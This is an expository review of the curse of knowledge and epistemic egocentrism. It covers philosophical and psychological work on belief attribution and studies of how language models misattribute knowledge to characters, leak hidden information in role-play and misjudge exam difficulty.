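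Reasoning only from another person's evidence can be hard even when all of that evidence is visible. The traders in the 1989 experiments could see the company reports the forecasters had used, but they also knew the actual earnings and could not reliably work out what the reports alone supported.

### What a belief is about

An interpreter still often needs his own knowledge to discover what someone else is thinking about. Davidson argued in 1983 that in the simplest cases we must take a belief to be about whatever causes it. The interpreter who knows what causes what is then in the best position to say what a speaker believes.

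Suppose Ruth's brother also put an identical set of keys on the table. Ruth picks them up and says she has found her keys. A visitor who has just arrived will think she is right. The interpreter knows about the swap, so he can say she has mistaken someone else's keys for her own. His private information has improved his interpretation, although he credits Ruth with none of it.

The same difference appears in how we report beliefs. If there is no second set of keys, we can truly say of the keys in the drawer that Ruth believes they are on the table. The interpreter uses the phrase "in the drawer" to pick them out. But it would be false to say that Ruth believes the keys in the drawer are on the table, if that means she thinks of them as in the drawer. Philosophers call the first report *de re*, about the thing, and the second *de dicto*, about what the believer would accept as stated.

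Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish what the speaker knows about an object from what the person being described knows about it. Suppose Ruth left her keys on the table and, without her knowing, someone moved them to the drawer. "Ruth is looking for the keys in the drawer" may describe which keys she wants or where she is searching. On the first reading the sentence is true, but it doesn't tell us where she will look. Interpreters can check their predictions by removing every description that Ruth could not have supplied and asking what she would do given the rest. She wants her keys and thinks they are where she left them, so she will go to the table.

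### One's own knowledge as evidence about others

So far the interpreter has known exactly what Ruth missed. In ordinary life we seldom know this about people, and when we don't, our own knowledge may be a reasonable guide to theirs. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes used a statistical argument of this kind to defend some of what psychologists had called the false-consensus effect. He argued that a person's own answer is a sample of one from the population, which is better than having no sample.

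Suppose a student wonders what share of her classmates can answer a trivia question. Before trying it herself, she considers 20%, 50% and 80% equally likely. She then finds that she knows the answer. If she is a typical member of the class, she was four times as likely to know it if the share is 80% as if it is 20%. The probabilities of the three shares become 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, and her best estimate rises from 50% to 62%. A classmate who started with the same opinion but doesn't know the answer should lower his estimate to 38%. Their estimates differ by 24 points even though both students reasoned correctly.

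If every share from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely, the best estimate would be two thirds for someone who succeeded and one third for someone who failed. In the video experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, students who found the helicopter's shadow without help guessed 41 points higher, on average, than those who missed it. Dawes's argument could justify most of that gap, because success at the task is some evidence that the task is easy. It could not justify the high guesses of students whose instructions had revealed the shadow, because being told about it was no evidence of what anyone could find unaided.

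The argument also holds only if the interpreter is typical of the people she is judging. A chemist who knows the boiling point of ethanol learns very little from this about whether the public knows it. The interpreter's own knowledge is also a sample of one, so it matters less as other evidence comes in. Suppose the student starts by treating every possible share of people who know the answer as equally likely, then sees that three of ten classmates know it. Her best estimate of the share is 33% without counting her own success and 38% with it. People seem to give their own answers more weight than this. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reported in 1994 that people did so even when they could see how others had answered.

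Speakers need some idea of what their listeners know, or they could not decide what to explain. In "How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know" (1999), Raymond Nickerson proposed that people start with what they know themselves, remove what they have reason to think is unusual, and treat the rest as a model of what a random person knows. They then adjust this model as they learn more about the particular listener. Nickerson thought that this procedure generally serves people well, but that they often apply it too uncritically and so credit others with too much knowledge. The review *Factors that amplify and attenuate egocentric mentalizing* describes a similar pattern, in which people often start from their own minds and rarely stop there, but their judgments keep traces of the starting point.

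Nickerson thinks the starting point is sound and the mistakes come from failing to correct it. Two errors that look alike can therefore be different. Someone who overestimates how many people have heard a piece of news may have drawn a poor inference from her own case. Someone who knows that Ruth was out and still leans towards the drawer has failed to set aside information that has no bearing on what Ruth thinks.

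### Goldman's simulation theory

Grandy's remark that we predict others by asking what we would do became a full theory of mind-reading, or how we work out what others think and want. Alvin Goldman defended it in *Simulating Minds* (2006). To predict Ruth, the interpreter pretends to believe that the keys are on the table and pretends to want them. He applies his own decision-making to these pretended states and decides to go to the table, but he attributes that decision to Ruth instead of acting on it.

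For this to work, he must keep his own belief about the drawer out of the simulation, a requirement that Goldman called quarantine. *Salience and Epistemic Egocentrism*, by Alexander, Gonnerman and Waterman, reports Goldman's view that projection happens when a simulation inappropriately fails to suppress one of the interpreter's own mental states. If the belief about the drawer gets in, he bases his simulated decision on the wrong input and predicts that Ruth will go to the drawer.

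Goldman took this pattern of error as evidence for his theory. The main rival theory holds that people predict others by applying general beliefs about minds, such as the belief that people look for things where they left them. Someone applying that rule to Ruth doesn't need to consult his own belief about the drawer, so it is unclear why that belief should affect his answer. But the rival theory can also explain the error if people's general beliefs include the belief that others tend to believe what is true. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defended a default assumption of this sort in 2003. The bias would then come from failing to override the default when the other person has missed something.

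The children in Birch and Bloom's study misjudged only people who knew less than they did. Anchoring does not easily explain this finding, but a failure to quarantine one's own beliefs can, because only beliefs that one has can leak into a simulation of another person's mind.

The small size of the adult bias is harder to explain. A decision-maker who believes the keys are in the drawer goes to the drawer, so a leak should change the prediction completely, not by a few percentage points. Goldman's defenders could say that leaks are rare and the small average shift comes from a few people who make the whole error, or that the interpreter's own belief enters at reduced strength and competes with the pretended one. As with Madarász's model, an average is consistent with either explanation.

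The sandbox errors about an inaccurate film raise a further problem, because nobody works out what a film shows by simulating a decision. Samuel and colleagues (2020) point out that one's own knowledge can interfere with any judgement that requires ignoring it. If the same difficulty causes the errors about films and people, the bias gives Goldman's theory no special support.

### Epistemic egocentrism

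Royzman, Cassidy and Baron (2003), in *I Know, you Know*, called the broader failure epistemic egocentrism, which they defined as difficulty in setting aside privileged information that one knows to be unavailable to someone else. This definition excludes the reasonable inferences that Dawes described, because it applies only when the interpreter knows that the other person lacks the information. They argued that developmental psychologists, using false-belief tasks, and researchers of adult judgement, using more sensitive measures, had studied this failure for years with little contact between them.

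Common features do not establish a common cause, and Bernstein's later results give some reason to doubt that there is one. The definition is still useful because it identifies the same mistake across different tasks, whether or not one mental process produces it.

Nagel (2010), in *Knowledge Ascription and the Psychological Consequences of Thinking about Errors*, used epistemic egocentrism to explain a puzzle about the word "know". John looks at a red table under normal lighting in a furniture shop and believes it is red. Most people will say he knows it is red. But if the story adds that a white table under a red lamp would look the same, and that John has not checked the lighting, they become less willing to say so, even though nothing about his eyesight or the table has changed.

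Philosophers called contextualists conclude that the standard for "knowing" something rises once someone mentions a way of being wrong. Invariantists hold that the standard stays the same, so they need another explanation for why readers' judgments change. Some had appealed to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something more likely because it comes easily to mind. Nagel rejected that explanation and proposed that readers who are thinking about red lamps evaluate John as if he were thinking about them too. A person with that worry would normally look up before deciding. John did not, so his belief looks hasty or wishful, and readers deny that he knows.

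Alexander and colleagues tested the proposal in four online studies, in which participants rated their agreement that John knows from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In the first, with 40 people, the average was 5.50 for the plain story and 3.78 for the story with the lamp. The second, with 187 people, varied whether only the narrator mentioned the lamp or John's companion Mary told him about it, and whether the story said that he thought about it. The averages for the four versions ranged from 3.50 to 3.93 and did not differ significantly. Alexander and colleagues took this as support for Nagel, because if readers assume anyway that John shares their concern, it should not matter whether the story says so.

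But a contextualist would expect the same result. If mentioning the lamp raises the standard for knowledge, John fails to meet it whether or not he has thought about lamps. The finding is therefore weak evidence that readers misjudge his state of mind.

The third study measured that judgement directly. After reading about the lamp, 93 people said whether John was considering it and whether he knew the table was red. Those who thought he was considering it were less willing to say that he knew, as Nagel's account predicts, but the correlation was only −0.21, so one answer accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other. Alexander and colleagues suggest that people may have little access to their own projections, which would weaken the correlation, but they allow that there may be other causes.

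Their fourth study tested whether people who enjoy hard thinking would avoid the effect. Among the 126 participants, the group that enjoyed it most rated John's knowledge 1.27 points lower when the story mentioned the lamp, compared with 1.60 points lower in the group that enjoyed it least, a difference that was not significant. Each version was read by 15 to 27 people in each group, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured a lasting trait instead of giving anyone a reason to try harder.

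Dimmock, in *Knowledge, Belief, and Egocentric Bias*, objects that Nagel's explanation requires a much stronger bias than psychologists have found. His test case adds John's wife, Alice, who is looking at the same table and has not heard anyone mention lamps. When John says she doesn't know the table is red either, he seems to be right. On Nagel's account, Alice does know, and readers think otherwise only because they project their worry onto her. But readers are explicitly told that Alice is not considering any way she could be wrong, and adults who learn that someone lacks a piece of information rarely treat that person as having it.

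Dimmock illustrates this with a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. Participants read about a doctor who decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. After learning either that the man survived or that he died, they rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). If they had treated the doctor as knowing the outcome, the two ratings should have been almost six points apart. Across a range of similar cases, the average difference was 0.7 points.

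The figures from Alexander and colleagues allow a rough comparison with Baron and Hershey's result. The rating for the plain story, 5.50, can serve as the no-bias answer. The rating when Mary tells John about the lamp and he thinks about it, 3.56, can serve as the answer readers would give if they fully attributed their own concern to him. When only the narrator mentions the lamp and the story does not say what John is thinking, the rating is 3.93, which puts w at about 0.8. The same method gives roughly 0.12 for Baron and Hershey's result. The difference may arise because readers of the lamp story do not know that John has overlooked the lamp, so some may reasonably suppose that he has considered it. Something besides projection may also lower the ratings.

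Dimmock also argues that egocentric bias should affect these judgements in the opposite direction. The story assures readers that the table really is red, but John and Alice have no such assurance. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that this should make readers overrate the couple's evidence and so be more willing to say that John and Alice know. That effect might cancel the one Nagel describes. In reply to a similar objection, Nagel had said that readers would not count the answer itself among the resources a person uses to reach it. Dimmock answers that Fischhoff's readers did not simply count it either, yet being told the answer still raised their estimates.

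Nagel also extends the bias from knowledge to worries, where there is less evidence for it. Dimmock notes that a tendency to think others share our concerns may be easier to overcome than the tendency to think they share our knowledge. In *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases*, Nagel says adults have "some difficulty" in suppressing their own points of view, but the explanation of Alice's case seems to need a stronger claim.

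Dinges (2017), in *Anti-intellectualism, egocentrism and bank case intuitions*, uses the same bias to defend a theory opposed to Nagel's, on which whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends on which possibilities of error are on the believer's mind. This theory also implies that Alice knows, and Dinges defends it by arguing that readers project their own mental states onto people like her. Egocentric bias alone therefore doesn't show which theory is right. A more direct test of the explanation they share would compare a story like Alice's, which rules out that she has thought about the lighting, with one that leaves this open. If a partial bias causes the effect, readers should be more willing to say that she knows in the first story.

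## Language models interpreting characters who know less

When a language model is the interpreter, its private information is usually in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A prompt containing the story of Vicki and the violin also reveals where the violin is, as the story did for Birch and Bloom's students. To test whether such facts affect a model's answers, researchers have asked it what a less-informed character believes, asked it what she will do next, and had it speak as the character. Recent models can answer the belief questions almost perfectly, but many fail the other two tests on stories that are no harder.

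### Asked what a character believes

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave a false-belief task to GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. They wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions, so that the stories could not have been in GPT-3's training data. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean watches her in half of the versions and is out of the room in the other half. The final sentence stops just before naming a place, and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to "box" and "basket".

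GPT-3 favoured the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The human figure excludes 513 of the 1,156 participants because they wrongly answered at least one of two questions about where the object really was. Including everyone who named either the box or the basket lowers human accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues trust the higher figure more because three quarters of the wrong answers to those questions named neither place, which suggests that those participants were not paying attention.

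GPT-3's answers also depended on the wording of the final sentence. It leaned towards the place where the book really was when the sentence described an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the..."), and towards the place where Sean had left it when the sentence described a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the..."). The first tendency looks like the curse of knowledge, but the second is the opposite. GPT-3 may simply have learned that writers tend to use "thinks" when somebody is mistaken.

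Right-or-wrong answers can hide a small bias, as they do with adults on the Sally task. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot therefore gave three OpenAI models the violin task, which asks for percentages, in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a volume from a workshop on how AI systems reason about minds. He varied the names, objects and colours over 1,350 trials. In every condition, GPT-5 gave close to 100% to the blue container, where the girl had left her violin, and close to zero to the red one, even when the prompt said that the violin was in it. Its bias weight w was therefore zero, and extra reasoning effort made no difference because there was no bias to reduce.

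Yongsatianchot compares this with the 11-point bias in the original study and concludes that GPT-5 lacks a human bias. The larger replications found a bias of about five points. People and GPT-5 differ much more in how they rate the blue container. People in the original study gave it only 71% even when they did not know where the violin was, and 59% when they knew it was in the red container. Most of their difference from GPT-5 therefore comes from spreading their answers over several containers, which GPT-5 does not do, rather than from knowing where the violin is.

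The older models did worse, though the curse of knowledge does not describe their errors well. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest across the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the prompt did not reveal the violin's new location and about 77% when it did, so private information improved its answers. In the first case, 70% of its responses treated the question as being about the violin's real location. Samuel found a milder version of this pattern in people, who scattered their answers more when they did not know where the ball was. Some of GPT-4o's other responses put 100% on whichever container now stood in the blue one's old position. When the violin was in the red container, this answer would look like an extreme case of the curse, but GPT-4o also gave it when the violin was elsewhere.

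GPT-5's perfect score may also be due to its training data, which may well include Birch and Bloom's story, published in 2007 and discussed in many papers since. The plot, with its four containers, departing girl and meddling sister, is still recognisable when the names and colours are changed. Yongsatianchot did not test whether GPT-5 had seen the story, but he asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 mentioned research findings in 46% to 62% of the reasoning it wrote before these predictions, for example that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Such figures come from simpler tasks with two containers, so GPT-5 was probably not reproducing Birch and Bloom's results. But it had recognised the type of test, and recognising a false-belief task is enough to tell which answer the experimenter counts as correct. Newly written stories, such as those about Sean,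 rule out word-for-word memory but not this kind of recognition. A harder test would use a story that does not resemble the classic task and a question that does not mention beliefs.

### Asked what a character will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story includes nothing about what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to work out that she can't see the chips through the can. Other stories involve hidden faults in second-hand goods, locked phones, and what restaurants and hotels do out of customers' sight. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged sound.

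Each story comes with three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after a statement that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models in the study. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
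|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

In nearly every story, GPT-5 correctly answered that the character was unaware of a fact, but in more than a third of the stories it then predicted that she would act on that fact. When asked whether her action was reasonable, a model that guessed would be right about half the time, but Llama-3.1-405B called a reasonable action unreasonable nine times out of ten. This error resembles that of the reviewer in Madarász's example, who blames a radiologist for missing a tumour that only later images made obvious.

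The word "reasonable" may account for part of this. A model could take the question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. People sometimes judge decisions by their results too, as Baron and Hershey's participants did with the surgeon. The question about Mary's next action cannot be read as asking whether her purchase was a good idea. If she does not know about the mould, she has no reason to report it.

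The awareness question may be too easy, since it mentions the hidden fact and the model only has to say whether Mary knows it. To test whether the models needed this hint for the other questions, Gu and colleagues added each model's own answer to the awareness question to the prompt before asking them. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% in predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. Llama-3.1-405B also predicted behaviour much better with the reminder, at 89.5%, but still judged only 25.8% of the actions correctly. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect on any of the three models that received it.

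Telling the models to think step by step helped less than the reminder did. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the question is what a neighbour who sees her will do. GPT-4o wrote out several steps about the danger of the snake and the neighbour's concern for safety, but none about how the neighbour could know about the snake, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

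Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, found similar failures in newer models. They took 500 stories that people had published online, had a model summarise them, and made sure that each contained a fact that a character could not know but would act on if he did. Annotators checked the results and revised about 40%. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus, who stops in the bushes beside an injured man. Mark calls the dog, and the model has to predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or ring the emergency services. Unlike in a false-belief task, nothing changes while Mark is away, so there is no earlier state of the world that a model could recognise as his belief.

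Two people who answered 50 of these questions got 92% right. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 69%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 67%. GPT-5.4 scored 61%, and GPT-4o scored 49%. With so few questions, the human score could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to bring it down to 69%. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason raised its score only from 57% to 58%.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation for the scores near 50%. To check whether the answer options were misleading the models, Yang and colleagues let them write their own predictions and had GPT-5 compare these with the two options. Only 7% of the predictions matched neither option, and the scores barely changed. A model that ignored the hidden fact would hardly ever have Mark call the emergency services without being offered that answer. The weaker models had characters act on facts they could not know in roughly half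 of the stories.

When the prompt told the models to pay attention to what the characters knew, their scores rose by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But the gain suggests that many of the models could work out what followed from a character's ignorance, and did not usually check for it unless the prompt told them that it mattered. Unlike the models, the two human participants needed no such hint, and in the studies of hindsight and perspective-taking described earlier, instructions to consider the other person's view did little to improve people's answers.

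GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus have successors, so these scores should not be taken to represent the best current systems. The most recent experiment on the subject included some of those successors.

### Asked to speak as the character

In many games and simulations, a program records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. It passes this record to a language model, which speaks as one of the characters. The model therefore receives conversations that its character could not follow. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether the character repeats them anyway. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about where someone has hidden a mirror, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion wants to know what the mechanics were discussing, and the character replies that it was a mirror in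 the warehouse.

A character might also name the right place by luck. To allow for this, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one scene, somebody says either that the glove is in the church or that the broom is in the stairwell, depending on the version. Net use is the percentage of replies that name the object or place from their own version minus the percentage that name one from the other version. Suppose a model ignores the hidden fact and has its character suggest the church in 10% of replies to both versions. These replies add 10 points in the glove version and subtract 10 in the broom version, so the average is zero. If every reply names the object or place from its own version and none names one from the other, net use is 100 points.

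The main tests used 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Net use was 67 points when the record showed that the character did not speak the language, and 72 points when the record marked the English speech as inaudible to the character. Every model scored above 45 points in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless text of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden object or place, so the models were getting that information from the speech.

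Most of the models could also tell what the character had perceived. In a separate prompt with the same record, Zhang asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time for the foreign-language scenes. In the scenes where they answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. Some replies contradicted themselves, as when a character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned an envelope and a parking lot. Two models misread the record in many of the inaudible-speech scenes, which explains part of their high scores there.

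A second study, with invented characters and simpler records, found the same failure for actions that the character could not see (61 points) and for private messages sent to someone else (72 points). The hidden actions test what a character could have learned, not how a room looks from where someone else stands. The leaks also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, they chose the first place 49 to 63 percentage points more often if the inaccessible fact pointed there instead of to the second.

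A rough calculation puts these results on the same scale as the human ones. When the companion asked directly what the others had said, net use was 82 points for foreign speech and 87 points for inaudible speech. When the characters could follow the same speech, they passed it on in 88% of replies. If zero is the unbiased answer and 88% is a fully informed character's answer, w is about 0.93 for foreign speech and 0.99 for inaudible speech, which means the characters behaved almost exactly as if they had followed what was said. The comparison with people is loose, because these weights describe what a character says, whereas those for the traders and the readers of Vicki's story describe estimates of what somebody thinks.

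Proprietary models, which developers run on their own servers, did far better. On the same direct question, net use was at most about one point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7; 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5; and 9.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their characters still passed on about 99% of what they could hear and understand, so the models did not avoid leaks by making characters withhold information. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked 26 points when the record listed only the character's languages, but 3 points when it could reason at length. Size alone does not explain the difference between proprietary and open-weight models, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71 and 78 points.

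### How the layout of the prompt matters

Gemma-4-31B leaked 51 points of inaudible speech in the first study but only 4 in the second, and Qwen3.8-27B leaked 60 and then 9. These two open-weight models seemed at first to have solved the problem in the second study. The rule about what the character could hear was the same in both studies, so Zhang looked for what had made the difference by restoring features of the first study to the second study's prompts, one at a time.

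Net use changed with details that do not affect what the character can hear. Changing only the layout of the record raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 points on a fresh set of scenes. The layout had much less effect on Qwen3.8-27B, whose net use rose from 9 to 68 points when the prompt included the longer description of the character from the first study. For two other models, the wording of the companion's question made the most difference.

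The best proprietary models were less affected. With all the features of the first study restored, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below one point, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from zero to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from about zero to 13.

These results make any single score hard to interpret, including a perfect one. GPT-5's perfect score on the violin task came from essentially one format. If Zhang had run only the second study, Gemma-4-31B would have seemed to account for what its characters can hear. Human answers also vary with presentation, but across the seven versions of the violin experiment, the average rating of the red container changed by a few points rather than from almost nothing to almost everything.

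### Why the information leaks

Zhang calls these failures a curse of knowledge. Most of the models answer correctly when asked what a character perceived, so the term would not fit them if it meant overestimating what the characters know. But the traders in the market experiments also knew that the forecasters had not seen the earnings. In people too, the error arises after they have understood who lacks the information.

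People and language models make the error on different kinds of problems. People showed a large bias when they judged company reports and almost none on Vicki's story, where the answer is easy to infer. It is just as easy to infer that the character who speaks no Spanish did not understand, but open-weight models give the wrong answer in most such scenes. Nobody has tested people on Zhang's scenes, though, and a person improvising a part might also reveal knowledge the character lacks. The closest human comparison is probably the director task, in which listeners reached for objects that the speaker could not see, because those listeners also knew what the other person could see and failed to use it.

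Another explanation is that models reuse whatever is prominent in the prompt. Facts such as a snake in a toolbox or a man bleeding in the bushes stand out in a short story, and a reader may suppose that the writer mentioned them because they bear on the answer. This would explain why the models did much better when the prompt drew attention to what the character knew instead. Simple copying cannot fully explain the results, because the models had to translate the foreign speech before they could repeat it in English, and Zhang did not count replies that merely echoed the foreign words.

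When all of a model's private information is in its prompt, it is difficult to tell whether the model is projecting that information onto someone else or just reusing text from the prompt. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models bargain over job offers and supply contracts, then gave the finished transcripts to a model that had its own stake, a private table of points. Only this table varied. The model identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when the table matched the negotiator's real priorities, and 51.6% of the time when the table reversed them. Li and colleagues call the difference egocentric projection, but the model's preferences were only numbers in its prompt, so a tendency to reuse those numbers would have the same result. The study also concerns what people want, which makes it closer to the false-consensus effect than to the curse of knowledge.

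Knowledge that a model acquired in training provides a cleaner test because it does not appear in the prompt, so reusing the prompt would not explain why the model draws on it. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Sunkyung Han and colleagues in which models recognised the limits of what a role could know but still answered beyond them.

Zhang suggests that the models learned the habit from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice, so a model trained on many of them would learn to continue scenes as someone who sees everything. To test this, Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. Net use was 76 and 81 points, only 6 lower than in role-play. This fits the idea that the models write as authors even when told to play a part, but it fits the other explanations equally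 well, since a model writing as the author has the same facts in the prompt and the same opportunity to project or reuse them.

Yang and colleagues also asked two people to find the mistake in longer stories where a character acts on knowledge he could not have. The participants recognised only 70% of the faulty stories, so published fiction may contain many such mistakes for models to learn from. But even if fiction contributes to the leaks in role-play, it does not obviously explain why a model in *SimpleToM* calls Mary unreasonable for buying the chips, since the model is judging her conduct there, not continuing a story.

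### Keeping private information out of the prompt

Developers could try to state the limits of a character's knowledge more clearly. In the first study, a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 models still leaked between 39 and 69 points. A rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by only about 20 points, and it also made characters 9 points less likely to mention things they were entitled to know.

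Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Across the seven open-weight models that Zhang tested with and without it, the average leak of foreign speech hardly changed. Qwen3.8-27B's leak of inaudible speech fell from 73 to 18 points, but GLM-4.7-Flash's leak of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes revealed what the speakers had said even after noting in its reasoning that the character did not understand the language.

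Dividing the job into two steps worked better. Zhang had the models list only what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from that list. This lowered net use by 65% on average and had little effect on what characters could properly say. The method depends on the quality of the list. Gemma-4-31B and three other models made clean lists and leaked almost nothing afterwards, but GLM-4.7-Flash put the hidden facts into 91% of its lists for foreign speech. Asking a model to rewrite the whole scene from the character's point of view also produced the opposite error, leaving out things the character would have understood. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark in Japanese to a note that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

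The leaks stopped in every model only when a program, rather than the model, filtered out what the character could not perceive. The program already has a record of who can perceive what, so it can replace each inaccessible event with whatever the character could observe. For example, an action that the character cannot see properly becomes "Alex appears to put something away." With this view of the scene, average net use across the 11 models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters mentioned permitted information as often as before. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but then the characters seldom mentioned the part they had observed.

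This remedy follows the definition of the no-bias answer almost literally, because a program runs the same model again with only I₀, the less-informed person's information, in the prompt. In the experiments of Loewenstein and colleagues, the best people could do was to rely on somebody who had never been told the extra information. Rerunning the model amounts to consulting a copy of the interpreter that has not learned it.

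Someone still has to determine what belongs in I₀. In a game, the program's record shows this, if it is accurate. Mary's supermarket has no such record, and a system that advises people about one another would first have to infer what each of them has seen and heard. The models' answers about who is aware of what suggest that they are fairly good at this inference, so a system could ask a model for it first and remove the inaccessible facts before asking anything else. This could go wrong, as the poor lists from GLM-4.7-Flash show, and Zhang's scenes were short and contained only one secret each.

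The method also works only for information in the prompt. When a model plays a pupil who has not yet learned algebra, its knowledge of algebra comes from training, so editing the prompt cannot remove it.

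## Language models judging what people find difficult

What a model learned in training may also affect its estimate of how hard a problem will be for a pupil. Such estimates could help test developers, who normally measure a new question's difficulty by trying it on large numbers of students, which is slow and expensive. If models make the same mistake as experts who predict how novices will do, they will rate a problem as easy for people whenever they can solve it easily themselves.

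### Rating exam questions

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of 4,183 exam questions. The questions came from the United States medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Results from real test-takers showed how hard each question was. More than 300 students had answered each medical question.

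The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the questions from easiest to hardest, one based on the model's ratings and the other on the students' results. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. Agreement was highest for SAT maths (0.41 on average) and lowest for the medical questions (0.13). The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

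A rank correlation does not show whether a model overestimates students overall. If a model rated every question 20 points too easy but kept the questions in the right order, the correlation would still be 1. The low scores therefore reflect the error that Tullis and Feder studied, which is misjudging which questions are harder. Li and colleagues also conclude that advanced models overestimate students, because the ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale. But the prompts did not explain what the numbers meant. For the medical questions, the models had to rate difficulty from 0 to 1, while the measured difficulties ran from 0 to 1.3. A low rating on an unexplained scale is weaker evidence of overestimation than too high a guess at the percentage of students who will succeed.

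Asking a model to rate the questions as if it were a weak, average or strong student sometimes improved its ranking and sometimes made it worse. Averaging the ratings from these three prompts and the original one raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think averaging helped because it cancelled out noise, not because the models managed to think like students. The weak-student prompt made GPT-5 use more of the scale, but its ratings were still too low.

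### Whether the curse of knowledge explains the ratings

Li and colleagues call their finding a curse of knowledge, and The Decoder repeated the label in its headline, *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle*. Part of the evidence is that models easily answer questions that people get wrong. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a weak student would, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. These results show that models outperform students and barely adjust their accuracy when told to. They don't measure how well models estimate what students know. A teacher who gets full marks on her own exam may still predict her pupils' results accurately.

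If greater knowledge made models worse judges of difficulty, the models with the best exam results should have ranked the questions' difficulty least accurately. The table shows six of the 21 models. The last column shows how often a model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right, which would be 50% by chance.

| Model | Own accuracy (%) | Rank correlation with students' results | Rated its failures harder (%) |
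|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43 | 0.04 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73 | 0.24 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87 | 0.35 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 0.44 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 0.40 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 0.34 | 67 |

Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better at ranking them by how difficult people find them. Across all 21 models, average accuracy and average ranking performance had a correlation of about 0.9. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy but ranked the questions less well than GPT-4.1 did. Knowledge may become a handicap only for the strongest models, but GPT-5 ranked the medical questions better than any other model.

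Projection more specifically predicts that a model will rate the questions it can solve as easy and the ones it fails as hard. The last column of the table hardly supports this. The models averaged 56%, so their ratings were almost unrelated to their own success. GPT-5's 67% is a little closer to this prediction, but it is uncertain because GPT-5 made only a few dozen mistakes in three of the four sets of questions.

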